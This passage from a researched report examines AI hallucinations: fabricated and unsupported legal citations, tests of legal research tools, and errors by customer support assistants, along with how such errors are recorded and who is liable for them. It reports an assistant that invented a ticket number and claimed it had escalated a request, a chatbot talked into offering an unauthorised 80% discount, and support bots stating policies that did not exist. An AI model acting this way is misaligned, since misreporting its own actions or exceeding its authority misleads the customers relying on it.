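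Nine citations in the order either did not exist or did not support the point, and the justices asked Leslie about them. At the hearing, she said she did not believe they had been in her draft. She later admitted using AI without checking the results, and identified twelve more bad citations in her earlier briefs.

The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and cancelled the trial judge's order. It required a new order, which neither side's lawyers may draft. It also urged judges to assume that AI may have helped to write any order a lawyer gives them. Two justices objected to the decision's admonishment of the District Attorney's office, because the District Attorney had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new rules. The majority replied that Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf.

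None of this settled whether Payne should have a new trial. Her side called it "a shame" that the state's misconduct was delaying her appeal (*AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor*, 2026).

In one Indian dispute, the false cases seem to have come from a tribunal itself. *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) reached the Supreme Court of India after rulings by the National Company Law Tribunal and its appeal tribunal. RawLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside NCLT and NCLAT Orders* explains that some of the judgments cited did not exist, while others were real cases with invented paragraphs. The bank told the court that its lawyers had never cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal upheld the ruling and referred to several of the same judgments. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions in July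 2026.

The Supreme Court had already dealt with a similar problem that year, when a trial court in Andhra Pradesh based an order on four fabricated judgments, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. Telangana Today's *Supreme Court flags use of fake AI verdicts by trial court* (2026) reports that the justices said such a decision would be misconduct rather than an ordinary error.

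In August 2025, a Montreal arbitrator, a private decision-maker who settles a dispute in place of a court, rejected a claim for millions of dollars against a public health authority. Courts usually can't overturn an arbitrator's decision just because they disagree with it, but they can annul it for serious procedural faults. The Quebec Superior Court annulled this one in April 2026 because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The two sides had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, as Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports.

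The Quebec judge did not treat the use of AI alone as a reason for annulment. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq lists three considerations: the nature of the breach, whether it affected the integrity of the proceedings, and its effect on the award. Here, the only legal support for the arbitrator's central reasoning was invented. An award that cited one invented case among many real ones might survive this test. It seems less likely to survive under the Indian judgment. According to SCC Online's *Supreme Court on AI-hallucinated judgments and fake citations* (2026), the court held that a ruling founded on fictitious material is "no decision in the eyes of law".

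### What clients, opponents and people without lawyers lose

The law generally treats a lawyer's acts as the client's own, so Affable lost its case because of Feldman's filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company could now sue Feldman for malpractice. It would have to pay for a second lawsuit to recover what it lost in the first. Howe's client has to wait for his appeal while a new lawyer starts again on the briefs.

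Courts can also penalize clients directly. In the New York case *LeTennier*, the court fined a lawyer $5,000 for hallucinated material. It also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. The client had filed several motions without the lawyer, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association.

Opponents lose time and money because they have to search several databases before they can be confident that a case doesn't exist. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a lawsuit over the medicines that the American military's health scheme covers, the plaintiff found fabricated quotations and misdescribed cases in a federal government lawyer's filing. The judge checked and agreed. Some opponents never recover the cost of this work. Avianca's lawyers didn't ask for their expenses, and MacMull's side needed a court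 order to get theirs.

People who represent themselves in court must meet the same standard as lawyers, and Rule 11 also applies to an "unrepresented party". In Quebec's first court sanction over AI, a judge fined a man C$5,000 for false citations in a dispute about an aircraft. He was representing himself against an application to enforce an arbitrator's award, as Mondaq's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade* explains. Litigants without a lawyer pay any penalty alone and have no one to sue for malpractice.

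Feldman complained to Failla that not everyone can afford Westlaw or Lexis. That was a poor excuse for him, because he could use both at a law library and the case he needed was already in his opponent's brief. It is a better excuse for someone with no legal training. Free websites let anyone look up a known citation, as Schwartz admitted in *Mata*, and doing so would expose most invented cases. But recognizing that a real case doesn't support the argument takes more skill.

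### Do specialist legal tools solve the problem?

Schwartz used a general chatbot with no legal database. Legal publishers now sell assistants that retrieve real cases and base their answers on them, which should make invented cases much rarer. But Howe used one of these products and still misquoted and misdescribed real cases. This fits the tests by Fan and colleagues, in which search removed most fabricated citations but left many unsupported ones.

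*Farris* is weak evidence about how often CoCounsel makes such errors, because the judges relied on Howe's admission and did not test the product. *Flycatcher* is even weaker evidence about particular products. Feldman named the legal research tools vLex and Paxton AI, but Failla found his account incoherent and did not establish which program had invented the cases.

The best-known test is Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which the Sixth Circuit cited in *Farris* as a warning about tools from trusted providers. In 2024, the researchers put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Some questions asked for general legal research or simple facts, some had answers that depended on the place or date, and some contained a false assumption to test whether the tool would correct it. The researchers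 graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's tool in 33%. GPT-4, with no legal database, hallucinated in 43%. The specialist tools were clearly better, but they still made far too many errors for a lawyer to file their answers unchecked. These percentages don't measure how often the tools invent cases, because an answer that cites real cases but makes one wrong statement of law also counts as a hallucination.

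The companies objected to the study. Thomson Reuters complained that an early version had tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which is not its main tool for researching cases. When the researchers then tested Westlaw's tool, it did worse. Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, on the kinds of questions its customers ask, had found about 90% accuracy. Its objection to the study's questions is reasonable, since lawyers probably ask fewer with false assumptions, but outsiders couldn't check the 90% figure. LexisNexis said that its promise of citations "free of hallucinations" meant that the links in its answers lead to real documents. That would rule out most fabricated citations, but an answer could still cite a real document that doesn't support it.

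Newer results are better, though they don't cover the same products. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared the legal research tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage with ChatGPT and with human lawyers. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, came close to the specialist tools. Models have improved a lot since both studies, so neither reliably indicates the error rate of a legal assistant in late 2026.

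Large firms with expensive tools still make these mistakes. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI errors in a filing. The firm had rules about checking AI output, but its lawyers hadn't followed them.

### Overruled cases cited as current law

Outdated legal answers often cite a real case that a later court has overruled. Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, about two years before the researchers asked. Because the case exists and contains that test, a lawyer could read the whole opinion without learning that it had been overruled.

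Lawyers relied on invalid rulings long before they had AI. Castel's order in *Mata* mentions a 1993 decision in which a judge admonished but did not sanction a lawyer who had relied on a single case without disclosing that a higher court had vacated it.

The same rules apply to overruled and invented cases, but a court may well be more lenient about an overruled one. Castel explains that a lawyer breaks Rule 11 by making an argument that existing decisions clearly rule out, but not by merely misstating the law. If a lawyer in 2026 told a court to defer to a federal agency because of *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, the argument would have no chance of success and the court could impose a penalty. If the Supreme Court had only narrowed *Chevron*, the lawyer might have a respectable argument based on what was left.

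None of the 2026 decisions described above depended on a citation to an overruled case. Lawyers have long used citators to check for overruled cases, so these may be rarer in filings than invented ones. An overruled case may also be harder for an opponent to notice.

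## What happens when a company's support assistant states a policy that is wrong or out of date?

Unlike a lawyer checking a case, a customer who asks a shop's assistant about refunds has no independent source to consult, and may discover that the answer was wrong only after paying. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the best-known dispute of this kind, which concerned two plane tickets.

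### Jake Moffatt's plane tickets

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by using a refund form, as quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the airline's site. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the journey.

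Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for C$794.98 and, on 16 November, a ticket home for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee said whether Moffatt could claim it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, a representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The representative also pointed to the link. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

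Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly making an untrue statement on which someone reasonably relies and loses by it. Moffatt had to show that each of five elements was more likely than not:

| Element | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It was selling Moffatt a service, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate |
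| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply allowed claims after travel, and the airline's policy did not |
| Air Canada made it negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

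The finding of negligence rests on the least evidence. Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had tested or maintained the chatbot, because the airline provided no information about it. A company that could show that it checked its assistant regularly might have a better chance of avoiding that finding, even if the assistant had given the same wrong answer.

Air Canada also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 and added taxes and charges. By the tribunal's calculation, Moffatt had paid C$650.88 more than the bereavement fares would have cost, and it awarded that amount in damages. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02. Air Canada asked to deduct a C$200 coupon it had offered, but the tribunal refused because Moffatt had never accepted it.

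### Why the airline's defences failed

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many accounts of the case wrongly attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

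The airline's other main defence was that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had little reason to follow the link because the reply already gave a deadline and a form, although someone about to spend C$800 might still be expected to click on it. A customer who did click would have found two contradictory statements from the same airline.

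Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal a copy. The tribunal rejected this argument for lack of evidence, so it did not decide whether a suitable contract term could protect a company.

The ruling does not bind any other court, because Canadian courts must follow the courts above them and this tribunal has none below it. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling is "not a court decision." Another judge could find Rivers's reasoning persuasive or ignore it, and a company that brought its contract and testing records would present a harder case.

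Lawyers in other countries still treat it as a guide. More than two and a half years later, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) used it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* to discuss the position of South African companies. Lawyers at the British firm Pinsent Masons expect courts, at least at first, to place the risk on the companies that use such tools, particularly when the other side is a consumer.

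### How an assistant comes to state a false policy

The tribunal never learned why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong rule, which could have been invented or out of date. Moffatt used the chatbot about three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it may have run on fixed replies, one of which somebody had written wrongly or forgotten to update.

An assistant that combines a language model with retrieval can go wrong in more ways. Suppose Dana wants to return a bike 20 days after buying it from Northwick. The shop used to give refunds for 30 days, but cut this to 14 days in June 2026, before she bought the bike. Four different faults could produce a false answer:

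| Fault | What the assistant has to work from | Reply to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| **No relevant document found** | The 14-day rule is in a scanned leaflet that the software can't read, so the search finds nothing about refunds | She has 30 days, a common rule among the shops in the model's training data |
| **Two versions conflict** | The returns page gives 14 days, but a list of common questions still gives 30 | She has 30 days, or perhaps 14 if she asks again |
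| **An old page is still indexed** | Northwick took the old returns page off its website, but a copy remains in the index that the assistant searches, and it ranks above the new page | She has 30 days |
| **The model fills a gap** | The search finds the 14-day rule, but Dana asks what happens after that, and no document covers late returns | She can have store credit for up to 60 days, which Northwick has never offered |

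A reply of "30 days" could come from a missing document, a conflict or an old page, so Northwick can't tell what to fix from the conversation alone. It needs a record of the text the software retrieved for Dana. With that record, staff could make the leaflet readable, correct the list of questions or delete the old copy, which is the kind of document that causes stale-document poisoning.

To prevent the offer of store credit, Northwick would have to write a rule for late returns or get the assistant to decline questions that no document answers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls such an error a "confabulation" and notes that an invented policy looks genuine to customers because it reaches them through the company's own support channel.

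Prices are harder to keep correct than refund rules because they change too often for a stored page to stay accurate for long. In early 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, gave wrong prices for basic items. Uri Gal, a professor of information systems, attributes such errors to a missing or weak connection to a live price database in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). His explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

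Comments from a Woolworths spokesperson suggest that Olive's strangest replies, in which it mentioned its "mother", were scripts written years earlier and not generated by the language model. Gal thinks that anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered them. Woolworths removed the scripts after customers commented on them.

### A login rule that Cursor never had

In April 2025, the programming tool Cursor was logging out people who used it on more than one computer. Some emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. As Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), Sam was an AI assistant and the policy did not exist.

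Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, a repost of a report from The Register, quotes an explanation from Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Truell wrote that customers were free to use several machines. The logouts appear to have come from a race condition (a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first) that occurred on slow connections.

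The model seems to have invented a policy to fill a gap in its information. Anysphere was still investigating the logouts when Truell apologised, so its support documents are unlikely to have contained the right explanation. The invented policy made the bug look like a deliberate decision, and Goldman mentions reports that users cancelled their subscriptions, but gives no number. Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the developer who had raised the problem and began labelling AI-written replies to support emails. The labels let customers see when AI wrote a reply, but do not make the policy in it more accurate.

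### New York City's advice to businesses

New York City's chatbot for business owners misstated the law. The city launched it in October 2023 using Microsoft's AI service, and promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In early 2024, reporters from two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot stated that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All of these are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers. Workers and tenants who never used the chatbot could have lost money or a home because of its answers.

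The answer about cash may have been outdated, because the city passed its law against cashless shops only in 2020. But businesses in much of the United States can legally refuse cash, so the model could also have applied the usual American rule to a city with a stricter one. The tests don't show which explanation is correct.

Earlier that March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case during a panel discussion and added, "That can't happen to government." After the reporters published their findings, the city put a more prominent warning on the page that told visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

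The mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after the first reports. The parcel company DPD acted much faster over a less harmful fault. According to the University of Sydney article, DPD disabled its chatbot in January 2024, shortly after a customer got it to swear and write a poem criticising the company.

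### A typing error that an assistant confirmed

In 2026, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer to say that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, more than doubling the price per roll. The 24 was a typing error for 48, and the real increase was about 5%. When the customer questioned the email, the company's AI agent apologised for the unclear message and confirmed the wrong price. Mitchell (2026) describes the case in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, based on a report by the news site SmartCompany.

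The four faults in the Northwick example don't quite cover this case, because the false information was recent and came from the company itself. Software that prioritizes newer documents could easily have made the same mistake. Checking the figure against the price list would probably have caught it.

Who Gives A Crap shut the agent down, sent the customer a correction and dealt with the cause. But an assistant that gives one customer a wrong rule may well have given it to others. None of the accounts of Air Canada, Cursor, New York or Who Gives A Crap mentions anyone going back through earlier conversations to find and warn those other customers.

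### When an assistant can act on a wrong policy

Some companies now let assistants issue refunds or change bookings. If Northwick's assistant could pay refunds and followed the old 30-day rule, it would send Dana money that the shop didn't owe. The opposite error could be harder to detect. If someone bought a bike in May 2026, under the old rule, and asked for a refund after 20 days, the assistant might apply the new rule and refuse. That customer might never learn that Northwick owed them the money.

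Well-documented cases of an assistant paying a wrong refund or changing the wrong booking are hard to find. One incident at a small British business came close, but the only source for it is a Reddit post from February 2026. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that a customer spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to offer a discount and then to keep increasing it. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts, but it eventually produced a code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

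The business avoided a large loss because the chatbot could write a discount code but could not make the ordering system accept it. Northwick could protect itself in the same way if its payment software checked the purchase date before releasing a refund, regardless of the assistant's answer. The British customer would also have found it harder than Moffatt to show reasonable reliance, having spent an hour persuading the chatbot to increase the discount.

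In another incident, an assistant reported an action that it had not taken. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos, needed to rename a Facebook page to earn money from it. Mitchell reports that after dozens of messages in April 2026, Facebook's assistant replied that it was passing the request to a human and gave him a case number. When Bennett asked whether it had misled him about creating a ticket just to satisfy him, it answered that it had made up the number. Mitchell calls this lying. The assistant's admission is weak evidence of a motive, because Bennett's question suggested the answer and the model generated the admission in the same way as the false case number. Whatever the motive, a customer could wait indefinitely for a reply to a request that no employee had received.

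In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), addresses support assistants that can, for example, process refunds. The CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent's actions just as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

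### How often support assistants get policies wrong

None of these cases gives an error rate, because each account covers only a few conversations or a small set of test questions. A company could calculate a rate by comparing a random sample of its assistant's answers with the policies in force when each answer was given. Outsiders don't have the conversations, so they have to ask their own questions, as the reporters in New York did.

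A November 2026 test offers a rough comparison, but it examined general assistants rather than companies' own. The e-commerce agency Keetrax asked five assistants for Black Friday deals in New Zealand. *Keetrax finds AI price search often wrong Black Friday test* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports that the agency took 60 deals from the answers to 20 questions and was able to check 58 on the shops' websites the same afternoon. Twelve of the 58, or 21%, did not match.

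At least one of the twelve was outdated. Edmunds (2026), in *Warning AI might send you specials that don't exist*, reports that Gemini priced an air fryer at $99 when that offer had ended and the shop was charging $379.99. Claude listed another air fryer at $160 that cost $399.99, but we can't tell from a wrong price alone whether it is old or invented. Answers about refund rules could be wrong much less often, because those rules often stay the same for years, while a sale price may last only a day.

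## How are these harms recorded, and what do the records miss?

Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions is the fullest record of these errors. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in law. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. By 23 November 2026, the database contained 2,334 cases.

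### What the database counts

Charlotin lists a decision if the court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. However, Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, and calls this "a judgment call on my part". Each entry gives the court, the date, the kind of party, the type of error, the outcome and, where known, the AI tool. Many entries involve no penalty. Of 50 decisions listed from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 16 ended with only a warning.

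| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day to his list, up from two or three in September. He told the reporter it was "starting to feel a bit too much". The list grew by about five cases a day until October 2026, then by 3.4 a day.

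### Who gets caught

The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in October, partly because its court records are easier to search. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025, involving 129 law firms and public offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer acted for the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and for the defendant in 31%. A tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

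These figures don't show whether small firms make more errors than large ones, or whether ChatGPT makes more than its rivals, because they don't account for how many briefs each kind of firm files or how many lawyers use each tool. Colleagues at a large firm may also catch a fake citation before anyone files it.

In Canada, self-represented litigants make up an even larger share. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions for the phrases judges use when they can't verify a case. The search found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Seven of the decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Self-represented litigants had submitted the fake cases in 87 of the 111 decisions (78%).

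Macintosh Zheng, who is developing a citation checker, calls the Canadian data a "floor". In 54 of the decisions, the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them. In 29, the court didn't establish whether AI had produced them, so the tally counts fake cases rather than AI errors.

In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Closer scrutiny might explain part of this high share. Lee quotes a warning that submissions from people without lawyers need "extreme caution" when they cite earlier cases. If judges follow that advice, they will find more of these litigants' errors than of lawyers' errors.

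### Why the counts disagree

Lee's 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases from courts and tribunals across the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected court cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's total covers one year and a smaller area than Lee's, but a wider range of problems. In one of its cases, a police officer had asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

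American totals differ even when they describe the same errors. Westlaw and Lexis attach a notice to any judgment that discusses invented authorities, and UNC Law Library counted the notices in early June 2026:

| Source | Federal cases | State and territorial cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

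The three counts are fairly close on federal courts but far apart on state courts. A likely reason, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), is that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. All three counts probably miss many of these cases.

The UNC librarian mainly criticizes how the publishers display invented cases. The fake citations have to stay in the judgment because they are part of the official record. Both publishers had sometimes linked them to real cases. They now try to leave them unlinked, and Lexis plans to explain what kind of hallucination each one is. The notices are also hard to count. Westlaw changed its wording in spring 2026, and the librarian found out only when an automatic search for the old wording stopped finding cases. The text of Lexis's new notice wasn't searchable at first.

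### Why a longer list doesn't mean a higher error rate

The number of cases on a list like Charlotin's depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing an invented case × share of those that a court catches and writes about

Here is an invented example in which the error rate halves and the number of recorded cases doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
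| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 4% | 2% |
| Filings with an invented case | 400 | 400 |
| Share caught and written about | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 80 |

The use of AI in court filings has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. The share is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. To adjust for this, the researchers compared filings with known hallucinations from Charlotin's database and with filings from before ChatGPT. Paraphrasing can also make AI text harder to detect, and it cut one detector's accuracy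 from 70.3% to 4.6% in a study cited in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*.

More people are also going to court without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that their share of filings, excluding prisoners, rose from a long-standing level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. People without lawyers are the largest group in Charlotin's database, so this increase alone would add cases to it.

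Opponents have more reason to look for fake citations than they did in 2023. Bloomberg Government reports that they have learned they can ask to be paid for the time they spend contesting a filing with invented cases. Some of the list's growth is therefore probably due to more checking.

Measuring the error rate requires a separate test. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and page reference belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5 and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence about error rates in late 2026.

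In the same test, newer models cited more cases per document. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being fake, and the errors are independent, a brief with 10 citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one fake, and a brief with 20 has a 22% chance. A model could therefore fabricate a smaller share of its citations while a larger share of its briefs contained a fake.

### Is the number of court cases now falling?

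In April 2026, Charlotin told OPB that the rate was still increasing (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). By November, his figures showed a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes this largely to better models and tools. If more filings are written with AI than before and courts still catch the same share of fakes, the error rate must have fallen faster than the number of cases.

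Some of the decline probably comes from a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases counted for the whole quarter to date, so the quarterly figures presumably go by the date of the decision. If so, 944 of the 2,334 cases were decided before 2026. Only 712 were in the database at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin found roughly 230 of them later. The totals for recent quarters may well rise in the same way.

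Errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law". These take more work to find than an invented case. If lawyers now check only that their cases exist, the list could shrink while unsupported citations become more common.

Charlotin doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the 719 cases recorded at the time "a drop in the ocean" of American litigation, but adds that the danger comes from undetected cases. Dividing recorded cases by all lawsuits would produce a misleadingly low rate, because it would treat every unchecked filing as correct.

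### What other records can establish

Other records have different gaps:

| Record | Frequency | Cause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court decisions | No, only errors that a court caught | Sometimes, but the tool is usually unknown | Fines and lost cases, but rarely the opponent's unpaid time |
| Public incident databases | No, mostly errors that made the news | Only if the company explains | Often, for the people in the story |
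| Audits of whole literatures | Yes, per paper or per reference | Not for a single reference | No |
| Tests by human raters | Yes, for the questions asked | Partly, if raters can see the sources | No, since nobody acted on the answers |
| Complaints | No, only errors that customers noticed | Yes, if the company kept the conversation and the retrieved text | Yes, as claimed by the customer |
| Developers' own reports | Yes, on tests the developer chose | Often, by changing one thing and testing again | Rarely |

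The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to collect incidents from news articles. Both help identify the kinds of harm that have occurred. But the number of incidents doesn't measure the amount of harm, because a single incident might be one wrong reply or a fault that affected thousands of people.

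An audit can give a rate because it starts from everything published, good and bad. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the rate Sakai and colleagues found for language-processing papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Zhao and colleagues also gave a rate but couldn't identify which references were fake. Neither audit could determine whether anybody had lost time or money because of fake references.

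Human raters can measure how often AI assistants give invented answers and how often they give outdated ones, but only if they score the two separately. The EBU's accuracy figure does not separate them.

Developers could learn the most, since they can switch off search or retrain a model and see what changes. But they choose which tests to publish, and a test of short factual questions would not detect errors involving Northwick's warranty page.

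### Why outdated answers and support errors leave so little trace

Suppose Northwick's assistant tells 100 customers that they have 30 days to return a bike, when the limit is 14. Ninety keep their bikes and never need the rule. The other ten try to return theirs after three weeks. Six give up when staff quote the real limit, three complain and get a refund, and one goes to a tribunal. Only the tribunal case is likely to leave a public record.

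The customer also needs proof of what the assistant said. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's reply, but most people don't save a chat about a routine question. On complaint forms, customers usually have to describe what went wrong with the product or service, but not whether a person or an assistant gave the answer. A regulator could receive hundreds of complaints about refunds without learning that one assistant had caused them.

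Outdated answers are even harder to identify than fabricated citations. A real researcher can notice being named as the author of an invented paper, but nobody has a similar reason to notice an old tax threshold. To show that an answer was outdated, someone has to establish both what the rule was on the day of the question and that it used to be different. By the time of a dispute, the company may have corrected the old page that caused the error.

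Charlotin's database does have a category for such errors. Pfefferkorn mentions one for cases that a later court had overturned, and Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, lists "outdated advice" among the types. Yet none of the 50 decisions from April and May 2026 has that label. A judge who finds an overruled case may reject the argument without asking how the citation got there, and the decision would then not qualify for the database.

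### Who has to report an error

Existing reporting duties mostly concern much graver events. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, with harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to report similarly grave "critical safety incidents". Neither law would normally require Northwick to report that its assistant had given customers the wrong warranty.

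American courts have no general duty to report AI errors to a central office, which is why the record depends so heavily on Charlotin's database. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report AI-related sanctions to their administrative office. That would produce a more complete count of sanctions, but it would leave out cases that ended with a warning and fabricated citations that nobody caught.

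## Who is legally responsible for an assistant's false statement?

Someone harmed by an assistant's false statement may have a claim against the professional who relied on it, the company that deployed the assistant, or the developer of the model. Courts mostly decide such claims under older laws on negligence, defamation and misleading advertising. Professionals and deployers have had little success in blaming the software. Developers have a stronger position, at least in the United States. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results.

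### The professional who relied on the answer

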